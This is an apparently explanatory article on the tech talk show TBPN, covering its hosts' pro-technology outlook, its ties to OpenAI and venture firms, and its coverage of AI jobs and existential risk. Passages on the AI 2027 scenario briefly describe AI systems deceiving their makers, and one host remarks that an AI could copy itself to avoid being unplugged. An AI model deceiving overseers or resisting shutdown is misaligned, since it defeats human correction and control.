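# TBPN's pro-technology stance on AI and its treatment of AI safety concerns

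## What is TBPN, and what stance do its hosts take?

TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, is a live talk show about the technology industry that streams for three hours every weekday on X and YouTube. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, founded start-ups before going into broadcasting, and they talk about funding rounds, share prices, industry gossip and artificial intelligence (AI). The audience is small but unusually powerful. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought the show for a reported "hundreds of millions" (Shontell, 2026, *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*).

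The hosts openly like technology and the people who build it. Their outlook is pro-builder, meaning that it favours the founders, engineers and investors who make and ship products. This outlook becomes awkward when the conversation turns to whether AI is dangerous. In that debate, AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control over them. Existential risk means the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. A doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and people who use the word usually mean it unkindly. TBPN put both "AI Safety" and "AI Doomers" in the title of a half-hour cut of the show on September 11, 2026.

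### From podcast to daily broadcast

Coogan and Hays met through a mutual friend in 2023 and first considered selling an energy drink to office workers. According to *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?*, Black's (2026) profile for Vanity Fair, they didn't want to spend their lives at beverage trade shows in Las Vegas. In October 2024 they instead launched the Technology Brothers Podcast, which they recorded weekly in a dark room at a members' club in downtown Los Angeles.

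To find their first listeners, the hosts printed out a post by a popular account on X, put on suits, and analysed the printout on camera as if it were a serious document. The person who had written the post found it hard not to share the video. One early subject shared it with about 100,000 people, Black reports, and the hosts moved on to the next popular account. They had no guests for the first few months. Coogan said in Newcomer's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI, Sam Altman & the Future* (2026), a podcast interview, that the two of them recorded a couple of hundred hours alone before they booked anyone. He thinks this still protects them from investors and publicists who might pressure a show that needed their clients as guests.

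The podcast went from weekly to three days a week and then five. In March 2025 the hosts renamed it TBPN and began streaming live from a studio in Hollywood. Dylan Abruscato, the show's president, said in Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026) that they made the change because AI news moved so fast that a recorded episode felt stale by the time it went up. Coogan and Hays typically spend the first of the show's three hours reacting to the day's news and to posts on X. One or two prominent guests usually join them in the second, and in the third, young founders come on for a few minutes each to announce products or funding.

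The show's look comes from sports television, with tickers, on-screen polls and racing-style jackets covered in sponsors' names. When Meta, OpenAI and others were bidding for AI researchers with offers of about $100 million in the summer of 2025, the show ran breaking-news alerts for each move and posted trading cards of the researchers, much as a sports channel covers a basketball player changing teams. Coogan opens each broadcast from what he calls "the temple of technology, the fortress of finance, the capital of capital", according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR report. The hosts ring a gong when a guest's company has raised money. They wore out two smaller gongs before getting a 36-inch model, and when Black visited, Coogan was admiring an 80-inch one priced at $40,000.

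Neither host watches much sport. Coogan told Newcomer that they borrowed the style because it came from outside the technology world, where everyone else was copying Apple.

The hosts' experience is in start-ups. Coogan co-founded Soylent, the meal-replacement drink, in 2013, and later Lucy, which sells nicotine gum and pouches. He then became an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, where he mostly met companies and learned about them. He stayed in that job for roughly the first six months of the podcast. Hays founded Branded Native, an agency for advertising on YouTube and podcasts, and then, with his wife Sarah Chase Hays, a financial technology company called Party Round, now Capital. Both men have also invested in other start-ups and were already wealthy when the show began. Several of the people they cover are therefore old acquaintances or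 former backers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested in Soylent more than a decade ago, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led Coogan's first large funding round.

### A small audience that advertisers pay a lot for

In the June 2026 interview with the Television Academy, Abruscato put the audience at around 70,000 unique viewers per episode across all platforms. A Fast Company item from the same spring, *TBPN*, carried by Magzter, reports more than 130,000 simultaneous viewers on good days. Both figures can be right only if the best days draw about double the usual audience, which is possible for a show that relies on breaking news, but the lower figure is the safer guide to a normal day. Follower counts were also modest at the time of the sale, when Michigan Public reported about 345,000 on X and 74,000 on YouTube.

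Jackson Dahl interviewed the hosts for more than two hours in Dialectic's *TBPN (John Coogan & Jordi Hays)* (2025). He wrote afterwards, in *Breaking down the magic behind TBPN*, that they deliberately make the programme for about 200,000 founders, investors, operators and technologists and refuse to explain the basics to anybody else. Hays told Black that some fans, such as the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, are "more valuable as viewers than guests".

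Advertisers evidently value the show. Hays sold sponsorships by the year, with one company per product category, and compared them to places on a Formula One team. Net Influencer's *Creator-Led Tech Show 'TBPN' Nearly Sells Out 2026 Ad Inventory* reported that he had almost no room left for 2026 by the end of 2025. Creator Diaries, a newsletter about online video, reported that the show was on track to bring in more than $30 million in 2026. When Eric Newcomer asked Coogan about a figure of $30 million, Coogan answered, "Something around there."

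Revenue of $30 million a year is at least arithmetically possible for TBPN, which has about ten employees. Twenty-nine sponsors, each paying $87,000 a month, bring in $2.52 million a month, or about $30.3 million a year. Over some 250 broadcasts, that is roughly $120,000 a show, or about $1.70 for each of the 70,000 daily viewers. Clips and the audio podcast reach many more people, so the true cost per person is lower. Advertisers don't normally pay $1.70 per viewer to reach the general public. Coogan told Newcomer that the business was never about selling views by the thousand, and that sponsors also got the hosts' marketing advice and the use of their contacts.

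This matters a little for the show's politics. Its revenue comes from a few dozen companies that sell to start-ups, so it has little commercial reason to court people who distrust start-ups. That doesn't mean the sponsors dictate the tone. The hosts were cheerful about technology before anyone paid them, and Coogan says they read out advertisements for Ramp, a business-spending company, before it became a paying sponsor.

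### What being pro-technology means on air

Hays chose the show's original name, Technology Brothers, because, as he told Black, "tech bro had become a slur", and he wanted to reclaim the term. The hosts started the show partly in response to technology reporters, whom they found too negative. Hays allows that such reporters sometimes mean well but thinks "they'll miss the true story". In his fullest statement of the position, he says the show is trying to find a line: "Technology is good, but we can still have real concerns around humanity". The concerns qualify his premise that technology is good.

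Coogan explains it more in terms of manners. He talks of "golden retriever mode", which means being friendly and not trying to look cleverer than the guest, and says he and Hays always wanted to put out positivity. He says that because they have been entrepreneurs, they know how hard it is and don't want to tell someone with a two-year-old company that the pitch made no sense. If a founder talks in clichés, they will make the point by jokingly applauding the corporate jargon. That seems a decent way to treat a beginner, but it is harder to defend when the guest runs a company worth hundreds of billions. Newcomer readily agreed about young founders but kept pushing on the rest.

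Coogan himself gave the clearest example of how the premise shapes an interview. Few people liked OpenAI's decision to put advertising into ChatGPT, but TBPN's hosts, who love advertising, celebrated it. Coogan told Newcomer that when people from OpenAI came on the show, the hosts therefore asked whether the company could hit its numbers, how far the business could grow and what the trade-offs were. "We sort of a priori agree on the strategy," he said, and he thought the discussion was better for it. An interviewer who accepts the plan can indeed get much further into the details, but the viewer never hears an OpenAI executive defend the plan to someone who thinks it is a bad idea. That would be a serious gap if the product were more dangerous than advertising.

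The hosts take the same attitude to language. "We just say AWS," Coogan told Black, where another programme would explain that Amazon Web Services is Amazon's cloud computing business. They are also open about conflicts of interest that a newspaper would try to avoid. They interview friends, mention Christmas parties at Thiel's house, and read sponsors' messages without irony in the middle of a conversation. After floods in Texas killed more than 130 people in July 2025, people falsely blamed a cloud-seeding company run by the hosts' friend Augustus Doricko, and the hosts gave him airtime to respond. Because the accusation was false, any fair-minded show might have done the same, so viewers can't tell from that episode what the hosts would do for a friend who was in the wrong.

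The show does air opposing views, sometimes through role-play. Coogan puts on a medieval helmet to "steel man" an unpopular argument, which means making the strongest case for a position he may not hold. There is also a helmet for the opposite, a straw man. He told Newcomer that the device lets two people who agree have an adversarial conversation, so the audience can pick a side. It's a good device, and many more serious programmes never try it. Still, the person making the case is playing a part and, unlike someone who really holds the view, can drop it when the questions get difficult.

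The hosts are not always cheerful toward journalists. They first noticed Black when she wrote a somewhat critical article for The Information, a technology news site, about Christianity in the industry. They spent about 40 minutes of an early episode criticizing it. (TBPN's listing for what is probably that episode shows the review running from minute 3 to minute 44.) Hays said she lacked the "literary chops" for the subject. He later called her to make peace and compared the whole thing to professional wrestling.

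### The charge of boosterism, and the hosts' reply

Outsiders have generally described TBPN as friendly to the tech industry. Peers, in *Why OpenAI's TBPN Deal is No Joke*, wrote of "schmoozy interviews with tech CEOs". Elizabeth Spiers, who co-founded the gossip site Gawker, told NPR that the hosts generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society, and that this belief comes through in the coverage. In 2025 Abram Brown profiled them for The Information and described an industry elite that had gladly accepted their "warm embrace". He also wrote that the show "feels none of the pressure for critical coverage most journalists in their position would". According to TBPN Digest (2025), a site that summarises episodes, Coogan and Hays took that line as accurate and not as an insult.

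They can accept it because they don't claim to be reporters. Coogan told Newcomer that sports channels have people who get scoops and people who put them in context, and that TBPN does the second job. Abruscato says publicists offer the show exclusive news dozens of times a day. He says he sends them to the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg or the Financial Times, whose reporters will ask the hard questions, and invites the founder on afterwards to discuss the news. This division of labour makes sense as long as founders do talk to those reporters first, but the hosts' friends in the industry have spent years advising founders that they can skip that step.

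The hosts do seem to dislike being called uncritical, though. In a November 2025 interview that Black quotes, Hays complained that outsiders usually describe them as sitting there all day going "Tech good!", and he clapped like a seal. He said they feel "responsible to call out the big players", including those who come on the show, and that they will question inflated valuations and unrealistic revenue forecasts. They had also begun talking more about harms such as job losses and chatbot-induced psychosis. He called TBPN the "Switzerland of technology" because it will host rival companies and rival funds on the same episode.

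The reply is partly right. The show has criticized Cluely, for example, a start-up that courted outrage to get noticed. Its founder, Roy Lee, came on three times, and the hosts eventually argued that a little exaggeration at launch is forgivable but that nobody can build a company on provocation. Coogan also says the show's hardest questions are about technical decisions and whether a business strategy makes sense, and a founder with a weak business probably does find those uncomfortable.

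But their criticism is limited. When a spying scandal broke out between the payroll-software rivals Deel and Rippling, Coogan and Hays wore tuxedos for about a week and made fun of both companies. They eventually asked whether the affair would hurt the business, and Coogan thought it mostly wouldn't. He told Newcomer that if the boss of a tyre company had spied on a competitor, Coogan's wife would ask whether the tyres were any good before giving up a busy Saturday to replace them. That is a shrewd forecast of what customers will do, but it hardly addresses the spying itself. Hays's comparison with Switzerland is limited in the same way, because he promises neutrality only between technology companies and the funds that back them.

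## How close is TBPN to techno-optimism and e/acc, and how does it differ from other tech media?

Hays shares his premise that technology is good with techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that people should speed it up. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the best-known statement of this view in October 2023. Unlike Hays, who allows for real concerns about technology, Andreessen treats most such concerns as the problem.

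### What Andreessen and the founders of e/acc believe

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that only technology can keep growth going forever. Economies can also grow by adding people or using more natural resources, but Andreessen writes that rich countries are losing population and resources have limits. He trusts free markets to spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, with the rest going to everyone else.

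Andreessen values AI so highly because he considers it a "universal problem solver". He argues that it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so anyone who slows it down lets people die, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". That argument works only if AI itself is unlikely to kill many people, which Andreessen never tries to show. He asserts that humans will always be the masters of technology, and he lists "existential risk" as one name for a six-decade "demoralization campaign", along with "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". His other enemies include bureaucracy, central planning and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with his accusation of murder.

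Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and opposes attempts to slow them. A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the computer hardware company Extropic. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he published that July as beff, sets out the theory more fully, starting with thermodynamics. Verdon argues that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of that energy. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a market economy does it better still, so he considers capitalism "a form of intelligence". He also borrows a theorem from evolutionary biology, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when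 its members differ more in fitness. He argues that regulators slow civilization's adaptation by reducing variety, and that people should instead follow the "will of the universe" toward bigger and smarter civilizations.

The physics doesn't support that conclusion, because even if the universe did favour such civilizations, nobody would be obliged to help it. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. The biology gives it little support either, since fitness in the theorem means success at reproducing, and a product can spread widely while harming its users.

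Andreessen put Verdon's account at the top of his list of "patron saints", followed by that of another e/acc founder, Bayeslord. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* pointed out that he also had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. But earlier that year he wasn't sure he was "a full effective accelerationist", according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of his live conversation with the movement's founders. The two texts also differ on whether the future needs people. Andreessen says the machines work for us and wants a population of 50 billion or more. Verdon has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars.

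### Where Coogan and Hays agree, and where they don't

The hosts' views on markets are close to Andreessen's. "We love business," Hays told the New York Times, and the show rings a gong for each funding round, so the hosts evidently regard private investment as good news. But their enthusiasm is for particular companies, and they have no grand theory of growth.

The hosts are further from Andreessen on AI risk. On April 4, 2025, TBPN opened with a long discussion of AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and other forecasters in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and begin deceiving their makers. In one ending, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the United States slows down, brings in outside researchers and regains control. Under Andreessen's manifesto, this scenario would count as demoralization, but Coogan called it "a good framework to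 be thinking about AI acceleration rigorously" and compared its authors to the best academics.

Coogan disagreed about speed, and found the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of about 2045 much more reasonable. He said that energy production had not started to accelerate, that a change in the law might have to wait four years for a new administration, and that a bomb at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could set the industry back years. All of these might stall progress by accident, but he didn't say whether anyone should slow it on purpose, which is the question Andreessen and Verdon care about most. Hays did see why control might be hard. He said unplugging the machine "sounds like an easy solution", but the machine might be copying itself. A few minutes later Coogan used the word "superintelligence" to introduce an advertisement for Ramp, and the two joked about the sponsor's chances of causing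 doom.

The talk included a sympathetic summary of a catastrophe scenario, which accelerationists don't usually give. But one morning's talk is limited evidence, especially since it dates from the spring of 2025. According to Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, when someone advertised a residency for people who make videos about AI danger, Andreessen dismissed the inner circle of AI doomerism as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" and Verdon called the effort "evil".

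Coogan and Hays disagree with Andreessen most clearly about jobs. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that human wants are infinite, so job growth can continue forever, and he told the venture capital podcast 20VC that "this entire labor displacement thing is 100% incorrect". The hosts worry about job losses, and according to Black they have also criticized the industry's eagerness to get into gambling and adult content. They seem less sure than a strict techno-optimist, who could argue that customers want these things and the market will sort them out. The hosts have five children under five between them, and when Hays explained his worries to Black, he talked about what education would look like in 12 years.

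In their best-known statements, TBPN's hosts don't discuss the stranger parts of e/acc, such as the will of the universe or minds leaving biology behind. Neither seems to have publicly accepted or rejected the e/acc label, although an offhand remark could easily have gone unnoticed in hundreds of three-hour broadcasts. When speaking to the New York Times, they used the term "tech-positive".

The e/acc label may matter less than it did. In *What is up with e/acc*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet notes that documentary makers keep seeking out e/acc as the opposition to AI safety, and asks whether the movement has many members. If it doesn't, a popular show that is simply pro-technology probably influences founders' thinking more than e/acc's entropy theorists do.

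Outsiders place TBPN closer to techno-optimism than to e/acc. Michigan Public calls techno-optimism the show's "defining trait". Black groups it with "right-leaning techno-optimist outlets", including magazines such as Arena and Colossus that run flattering profiles of founders. She describes these outlets as a circular system that Silicon Valley both funds and watches. Her "techno-optimist" label fits if it means generally expecting technology to make life better, but not if it means agreeing with the manifesto, given what the hosts have said about jobs and AI 2027. The "right-leaning" label is based more on the hosts' friends and their relaxed view of technology investors in Washington than on any endorsement of a party.

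### What the ties to venture firms can show

Some of those friends wrote the ideas down, including Andreessen, who has been on TBPN at least twice. The first conversation, Andreessen, Hays and Coogan's *Marc Andreessen* (2025), took place on stage in Las Vegas at a16z's annual conference for the investors whose money it manages, and the firm then released it on its own podcast. In July 2025, a16z hired a former TBPN employee for its "New Media" team. In August, its podcast released a second *Marc Andreessen* (2025), again with Hays and Coogan. Coogan's links to a16z and Founders Fund are older than the show.

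TBPN also took advice on its launch from Lulu Cheng Meservey, a publicist who represents many conservative companies. In 2024 she published "Go Direct: The Manifesto", in which she warns founders against giving up "control over their narratives to media" and tells them to develop their own voices on social media. Her manifesto probably explains more about TBPN than Andreessen's does. Hays and Coogan share her complaint about reporters, and they let founders speak at length to people who have been founders themselves. But a founder who goes on TBPN isn't quite going direct, because Hays and Coogan still choose the subjects and ask the questions. How useful they are to the founder depends on whether viewers believe they would notice a bad answer.

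These ties help explain how the hosts get their guests and give the hosts a reason to stay on good terms with a few powerful firms, but they don't show what the hosts believe or that anybody at a16z or Founders Fund has told them what to say. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who specializes in AI, also had Andreessen on his podcast in 2023. Later that year he published a criticism of the manifesto, and Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Interviewers can have the same guest and come away with different opinions, so what matters is whether they are willing to lose the guest. The TBPN hosts haven't yet had a public falling-out of that kind with Andreessen.

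### TBPN next to other shows

Hays had a good argument for why TBPN was better than an investor's podcast. "If one venture fund creates a media product, it's default boring," he told Black, because the fund will promote the companies it owns. The a16z Show is the obvious example. On January 1, 2026, it released *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a repeat of Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in which one co-founder of the firm put listeners' questions about the manifesto to the other. Hays's argument became harder to make three months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN.

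Most of the alternatives have some stake in the industry too. Four entrepreneurs and venture capitalists host All-In, a weekly podcast. Mike Solana, who founded the online publication Pirate Wires, has also been an executive at Founders Fund. Patel's podcast is his own and carries advertising. Longview's *The Last Invention*, a reported series about AI, is unusual in relying on its subscribers.

All-In is the most involved in politics. One of its hosts, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and in November 2025 the New York Times examined his investments in companies affected by his work. Newcomer's *OF COURSE, Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI* asked whether this was a historic conflict of interest, while Hays defended choosing someone with industry experience. Black describes Pirate Wires as strongly libertarian. It has published an essay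 by Bayeslord that Moment of Zen's *What does E/acc stand for?* recommends.

TBPN mostly covers politics when it involves people in technology. In July 2025 Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, wrote that Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, "comes from a culture that lies about everything". TBPN ran several segments on the uproar. They focused on the trouble Maguire was in, whereas All-In might well have focused on the election. Black thinks All-In's growing interest in the culture war left an opening for a more cheerful programme, and TBPN has filled it.

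Andreessen's interviews allow a rough comparison of how hard each show pushes its guests. Patel's questions in *Marc Andreessen* included whether NFTs, the digital collectibles that a16z had backed, were useless, whether Andreessen should have been funding flying cars instead, and where his firm was most vulnerable. According to a16z's summaries, the two TBPN conversations covered open-source AI, the firm's new branding, advertising in chatbots and whether Apple's AI strategy was risky. Neither summary mentions the manifesto or AI risk. The firm had good reason to leave out any sharp exchanges, but the summaries still suggest that TBPN asked Andreessen mostly about the industry, including other companies' mistakes, while Patel asked him about his own.

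Wired is at the other end. Its staff believe the point of technology journalism is to hold powerful companies and people accountable, according to CJR's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026). This has made the magazine very unpopular with many people in the industry, who are probably slower to return its calls than Coogan's.

Patel has given people who worry about AI their longest hearing. In April 2025 he interviewed two of the AI 2027 authors for about three hours and made them defend their assumptions one at a time. On November 20, 2025, The Last Invention covered the dispute between accelerationists and AI safety advocates and let Verdon speak for his own side. Even a16z has published a debate on the subject. In its *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 9, 2026), Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued over whether anyone can or should steer AI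 progress and over the danger of concentrated power. a16z's listeners therefore heard some of the case for steering as well as the manifesto's position.

TBPN's discussion of AI 2027 was much shorter than Patel's, and the hosts referred viewers to his interview for the full debate. Coogan said Patel did "a fantastic job playing the role of the debater" even though he more or less agreed with his guests about superintelligence. Coogan evidently sees the value of a sceptical interview, but he chose not to conduct one with OpenAI about its advertising.

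### Entertainers or journalists

The harshest complaint about TBPN's soft questions appeared the week OpenAI bought the show. Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI* argued that the sale would change nothing, because TBPN was already "indistinguishable from marketing". It said executives such as Larry Ellison and Alex Karp love going on the show because they know they will face "no hard questions". The article grants that the hosts are funny and know the industry well, and it praises their sports-style coverage of who has hired whom. But it objects that their irreverence is only a style and commits them to nothing.

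That goes too far, because a marketing department wouldn't have criticized Cluely or spent 15 minutes on a scenario in which a thinly disguised OpenAI builds the machine that kills everyone. But Defector is right that the most powerful guests have had little to fear from the show.

Emily Sundberg, a newsletter writer, has replied to this sort of criticism that the hosts are as much entertainers as journalists. She co-hosted a party with them in New York in July 2025, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the hosts describe themselves similarly. They told the New York Times that they don't consider themselves journalists. "We're either journalists or analysts or comedians or...something else," Coogan shouted across the studio, adding that they would work it out over the next five years.

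The reply is a fair defence of the gong and the helmets, since nobody expects a comedian to cross-examine a guest. It is a weaker defence of the interviews, because guests bring real news to TBPN. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its executives gave the show the kind of access that Black says technology reporters have spent years begging for. Mark Zuckerberg, who according to Defector loathes the press and avoids interviews, sat down with the hosts at his company's conference that year. TBPN's gentle treatment of such executives wouldn't matter much if they spoke to reporters just as readily, but many don't, so the hosts are sometimes the only people who can ask them hard questions.

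## How does the show treat AI risk, regulation and safety-minded labs?

Coogan and Hays worry most readily about concrete harms from AI, such as lost jobs and chatbots that feed people's delusions. They enjoy arguing over forecasts and have often joked about people who fear extinction. TBPN airs about 750 hours a year, so this description is based on example segments rather than a measured sample, and someone who watched every day might well pick others.

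### Harms that people can already see

The hosts have criticized several of the industry's habits, including gambling and an interest in adult content. Gambling is the most awkward of these for them to criticize because Polymarket sponsored the show in 2025 and Kalshi in 2026. Both companies run prediction markets, where customers bet on real events. On TBPN's April 1, 2025 show, Coogan pointed out the Polymarket ticker on the screen and Hays called it "such a beautiful way to understand the world". Unlike casinos, prediction markets produce useful forecasts, but their customers can also lose money they need for rent.

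The hosts want to see job losses before calling for a response. Coogan said in the same broadcast that if unemployment were really rising, "we do need to talk about this". He suggested a tax benefit for human workers and mentioned Sam Altman's interest in a universal basic income. Since unemployment was still low, he concluded that AI was doing no damage. That is a fair reading of the figures, but if a government waits for them to worsen, people will lose their jobs before it has designed a tax benefit.

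After Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, laid off 40% of its staff, TBPN discussed the cuts in *Anthropic vs DoW, Ben Thompson Joins, Ellison Says The Biggest Number* (2026), broadcast on March 2. Hays said that companies often credit AI for layoffs because it sounds better than admitting they had thousands too many employees. He had seen viral Instagram videos that treated such announcements as proof of mass job losses. He also read out a post predicting that every campaigner against AI would soon cite Block's "false data point", and said he had been making the same argument. Coogan also thought Block was simply bloated, but he expected other chief executives to follow with smaller cuts. Their scepticism is reasonable, since a boss with a falling share price has a motive to talk about efficiency. It discredits the companies' claims about AI but doesn't establish how many jobs AI has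 eliminated.

Hays has also said that executives who boast of displacing labour should "say it better". He may mean that the industry frightens the public by talking badly, in which case executives would keep the same plans and describe them more politely to the people who lose their jobs. A kinder reading is that executives need something better to say, such as what the displaced workers will do next, and Hays is telling them to work that out. The Block discussion gives some support to both readings, because he objected that the boast was untrue and also that it helped the industry's opponents.

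The show's concern is probably with how AI companies present themselves, because it returns to the subject so often, though Coogan raises it more than Hays does. Coogan said in April 2025 that a person advising governments on AI and employment would be valuable to OpenAI, but "almost in, like, the PR department". He complained of bad "optics" when OpenAI seemed to want government help, and of a missed "comms opportunity" when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Many people would still fear for their jobs even if every executive communicated well.

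### Forecasts as market news

In the summer of 2025 Dwarkesh Patel joined the hosts to discuss how soon companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Coogan valued the segment as news for markets. He had a point, because investors in chips and data centres are betting on when AGI will arrive, and a delay of a few years could ruin some of them. But the date also matters for safety, because the sooner AGI arrives, the less time people have to learn how to control it.

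Coogan set out his own forecast most fully in February 2026, in reply to a viral essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compared the moment to February 2020, about three weeks before everything changed, when the few people stockpiling toilet paper seemed strange. The essay had 45 million views by the time Shumer appeared on TBPN on February 11.

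In *AI Is Not Covid*, published in the show's newsletter that day, Coogan first objected to the math behind the comparison. An exponential curve keeps multiplying, but Covid infections followed a logistic curve, which looks exponential early on and then flattens as it nears a limit. About a billion people reported infections, and that number could never grow tenfold because there are only 8 billion people on Earth. He argued that AI will feel like a series of logistic curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust between them.

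The mathematics is right, but it doesn't help his case much. Coogan estimates that humanity is 13 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, away from capturing all of the sun's energy. Humanity also spends less than 1% of its present energy on AI, which adds about two more. So AI has far more room to grow than the virus had. And people who took precautions in February 2020 were right about what would happen in March, even though the virus's growth eventually slowed.

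Coogan's better argument is that people whose work is several steps removed from software had no reason to change course that month. New coding models would transform software engineering, he wrote, but patients still want human surgeons, and parents won't leave their children with a humanoid robot. He added that American employers had just created 130,000 jobs in a month, many of them in health care, when economists expected 65,000. One month's hiring is weak evidence about models that had only just come out. Coogan did agree with Shumer that people outside technology often judged AI by outdated failures, such as pictures of six-fingered hands, and he wanted them to know how good the new models were.

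Shumer got about 15 minutes on the show to respond. According to Coogan and Hays' episode notes, he described models that could handle complex tasks on their own and urged people to become proficient with them. Shumer and Coogan therefore disagreed about how quickly and widely AI would disrupt work. Coogan's article did not address whether people would stay in control of AI.

TBPN aired several views on AI and jobs in February 2026. On February 18 the writer Freddie deBoer told the hosts that he expected "a more or less normal economy" in three years. Five days later, TBPN's *CitriniPocalypse, Dot Com Lore, Gene-Edited Polo Horses* (2026) opened with 18 minutes on an essay about AI's economic effects from Citrini, an investment research firm. The hosts then spent 12 minutes on "The Durability of Institutional Inertia", and later interviewed Alap Shah, an entrepreneur who pointed to a large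 fall in information-sector jobs since 2022. On February 25 a host cited a finding that 80% of firms saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment.

That is a good range of opinion for an openly pro-technology programme. But Coogan seems to have been excited by the Citrini affair because of its effect on share prices. "We are the sell side research now," he said on TBPN on February 24, meaning that independent writers had replaced the banks' analysts in moving markets.

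### Extinction, and the demand for a body

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine much smarter than people would kill everybody, so nobody should build one. A brief search found no TBPN segment on the book, but the hosts were on the air for about 60 hours that month and may well have discussed it.

Coogan and Hays had discussed Yudkowsky on April 1, 2025, three days before their sympathetic talk about AI 2027. They read aloud and commented on a Wall Street Journal extract from *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. The extract covered why OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. In one scene, Peter Thiel warns Altman over dinner that Yudkowsky has "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

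Coogan began by saying that everyone is "somewhat AGI doomer" and that nobody's p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes catastrophe, is either zero or 100%. People differ, he said, over how to deal with the risk. He preferred those who set out to build an AI that doesn't kill us to Yudkowsky and the effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. According to Coogan, they believe that disaster will come and "there's nothing we can do". Hays joked, "Give me money for my institute."

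This gets Yudkowsky's position wrong. Hays had just read out that Yudkowsky expected everyone to die unless AI research was halted, which means Yudkowsky thought there was something we could do. Neither host considered a halt, so viewers heard a choice between building safe AI and giving up.

The hosts then turned to OpenAI's safety reviews. Hagey writes that Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Coogan wanted to know what the enhancements were. "We have to produce some sort of corpse here," he said, arguing that people had been using GPT-4 for years without harm. He repeated the demand, saying "Show me the damage," when the extract came to a paper in which Toner repeated criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety.

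It was fair to complain that the extract never explained what was dangerous about the enhancements. But if the danger is extinction, waiting for someone to die before acting would be too late, and companies review products before release to prevent deaths. The false assurance would matter even if GPT-4 was harmless, because a board that can't get a straight answer about a safe product is unlikely to get one about a dangerous one. Coogan did accept a related complaint, that Altman had played colleagues off against each other.

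Hays was more interested in Toner's motives. He thought safety specialists whose jobs didn't yet matter much were craving importance, and that her paper "just screams like, I want attention". Coogan doubted the conviction of frightened employees too. OpenAI could take back equity from people who left without signing a non-disclosure agreement. He argued that anyone who truly expected a model to kill humanity would go to the press anyway, because the shares would be worthless. That argument works for an employee who is certain and has proof, but someone who puts the risk at one in ten would still need money in the more likely case that humanity survives.

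Hays also argued that even if Altman shared the effective altruists' fears, he would have to ignore some of the board's wishes, because if a competitor got there first "none of it even matters". AI companies often make this argument themselves. Nobody asked what would happen if every competitor reasoned that way and took the same shortcuts.

Some of the discussion was more serious. Coogan argued that a model good at biology might help someone in a basement create a new smallpox, and said such systems obviously need guardrails, though he found the worry a little overblown. He also thought companies should check products for safety before launch, just as Instagram should check whether a new algorithm promotes anorexia. But the hosts also proposed an FDA for podcasts, with approvals that would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Coogan then introduced the next part of OpenAI's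 story as "equally ridiculous things".

Nobody who shared Toner's or Yudkowsky's concerns took part in the discussion, while two OpenAI employees were due on the show later that day. Coogan did tell viewers that Altman had invested in his first company. Along with the AI 2027 discussion, the segment suggests that the hosts will listen to a detailed catastrophe scenario from forecasters but lose patience when someone uses the same fear to restrain a company they admire.

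### A rule against politics, with exceptions

The hosts often discuss AI policy despite their rule against politics. Coogan has said that they ask how good AI is at a task and leave policy to others, which would be a sensible limit for two former founders.

The clearest case is the November 2025 dispute over David Sacks's investments, when Hays argued for having someone with industry experience in the job. Who should hold public office, and what shares they may own while in it, is a political question, so his defence fits the rule on politics only if "politics" means elections and party fights. It also doesn't answer the complaint, because an official can know the industry well and still sell the investments.

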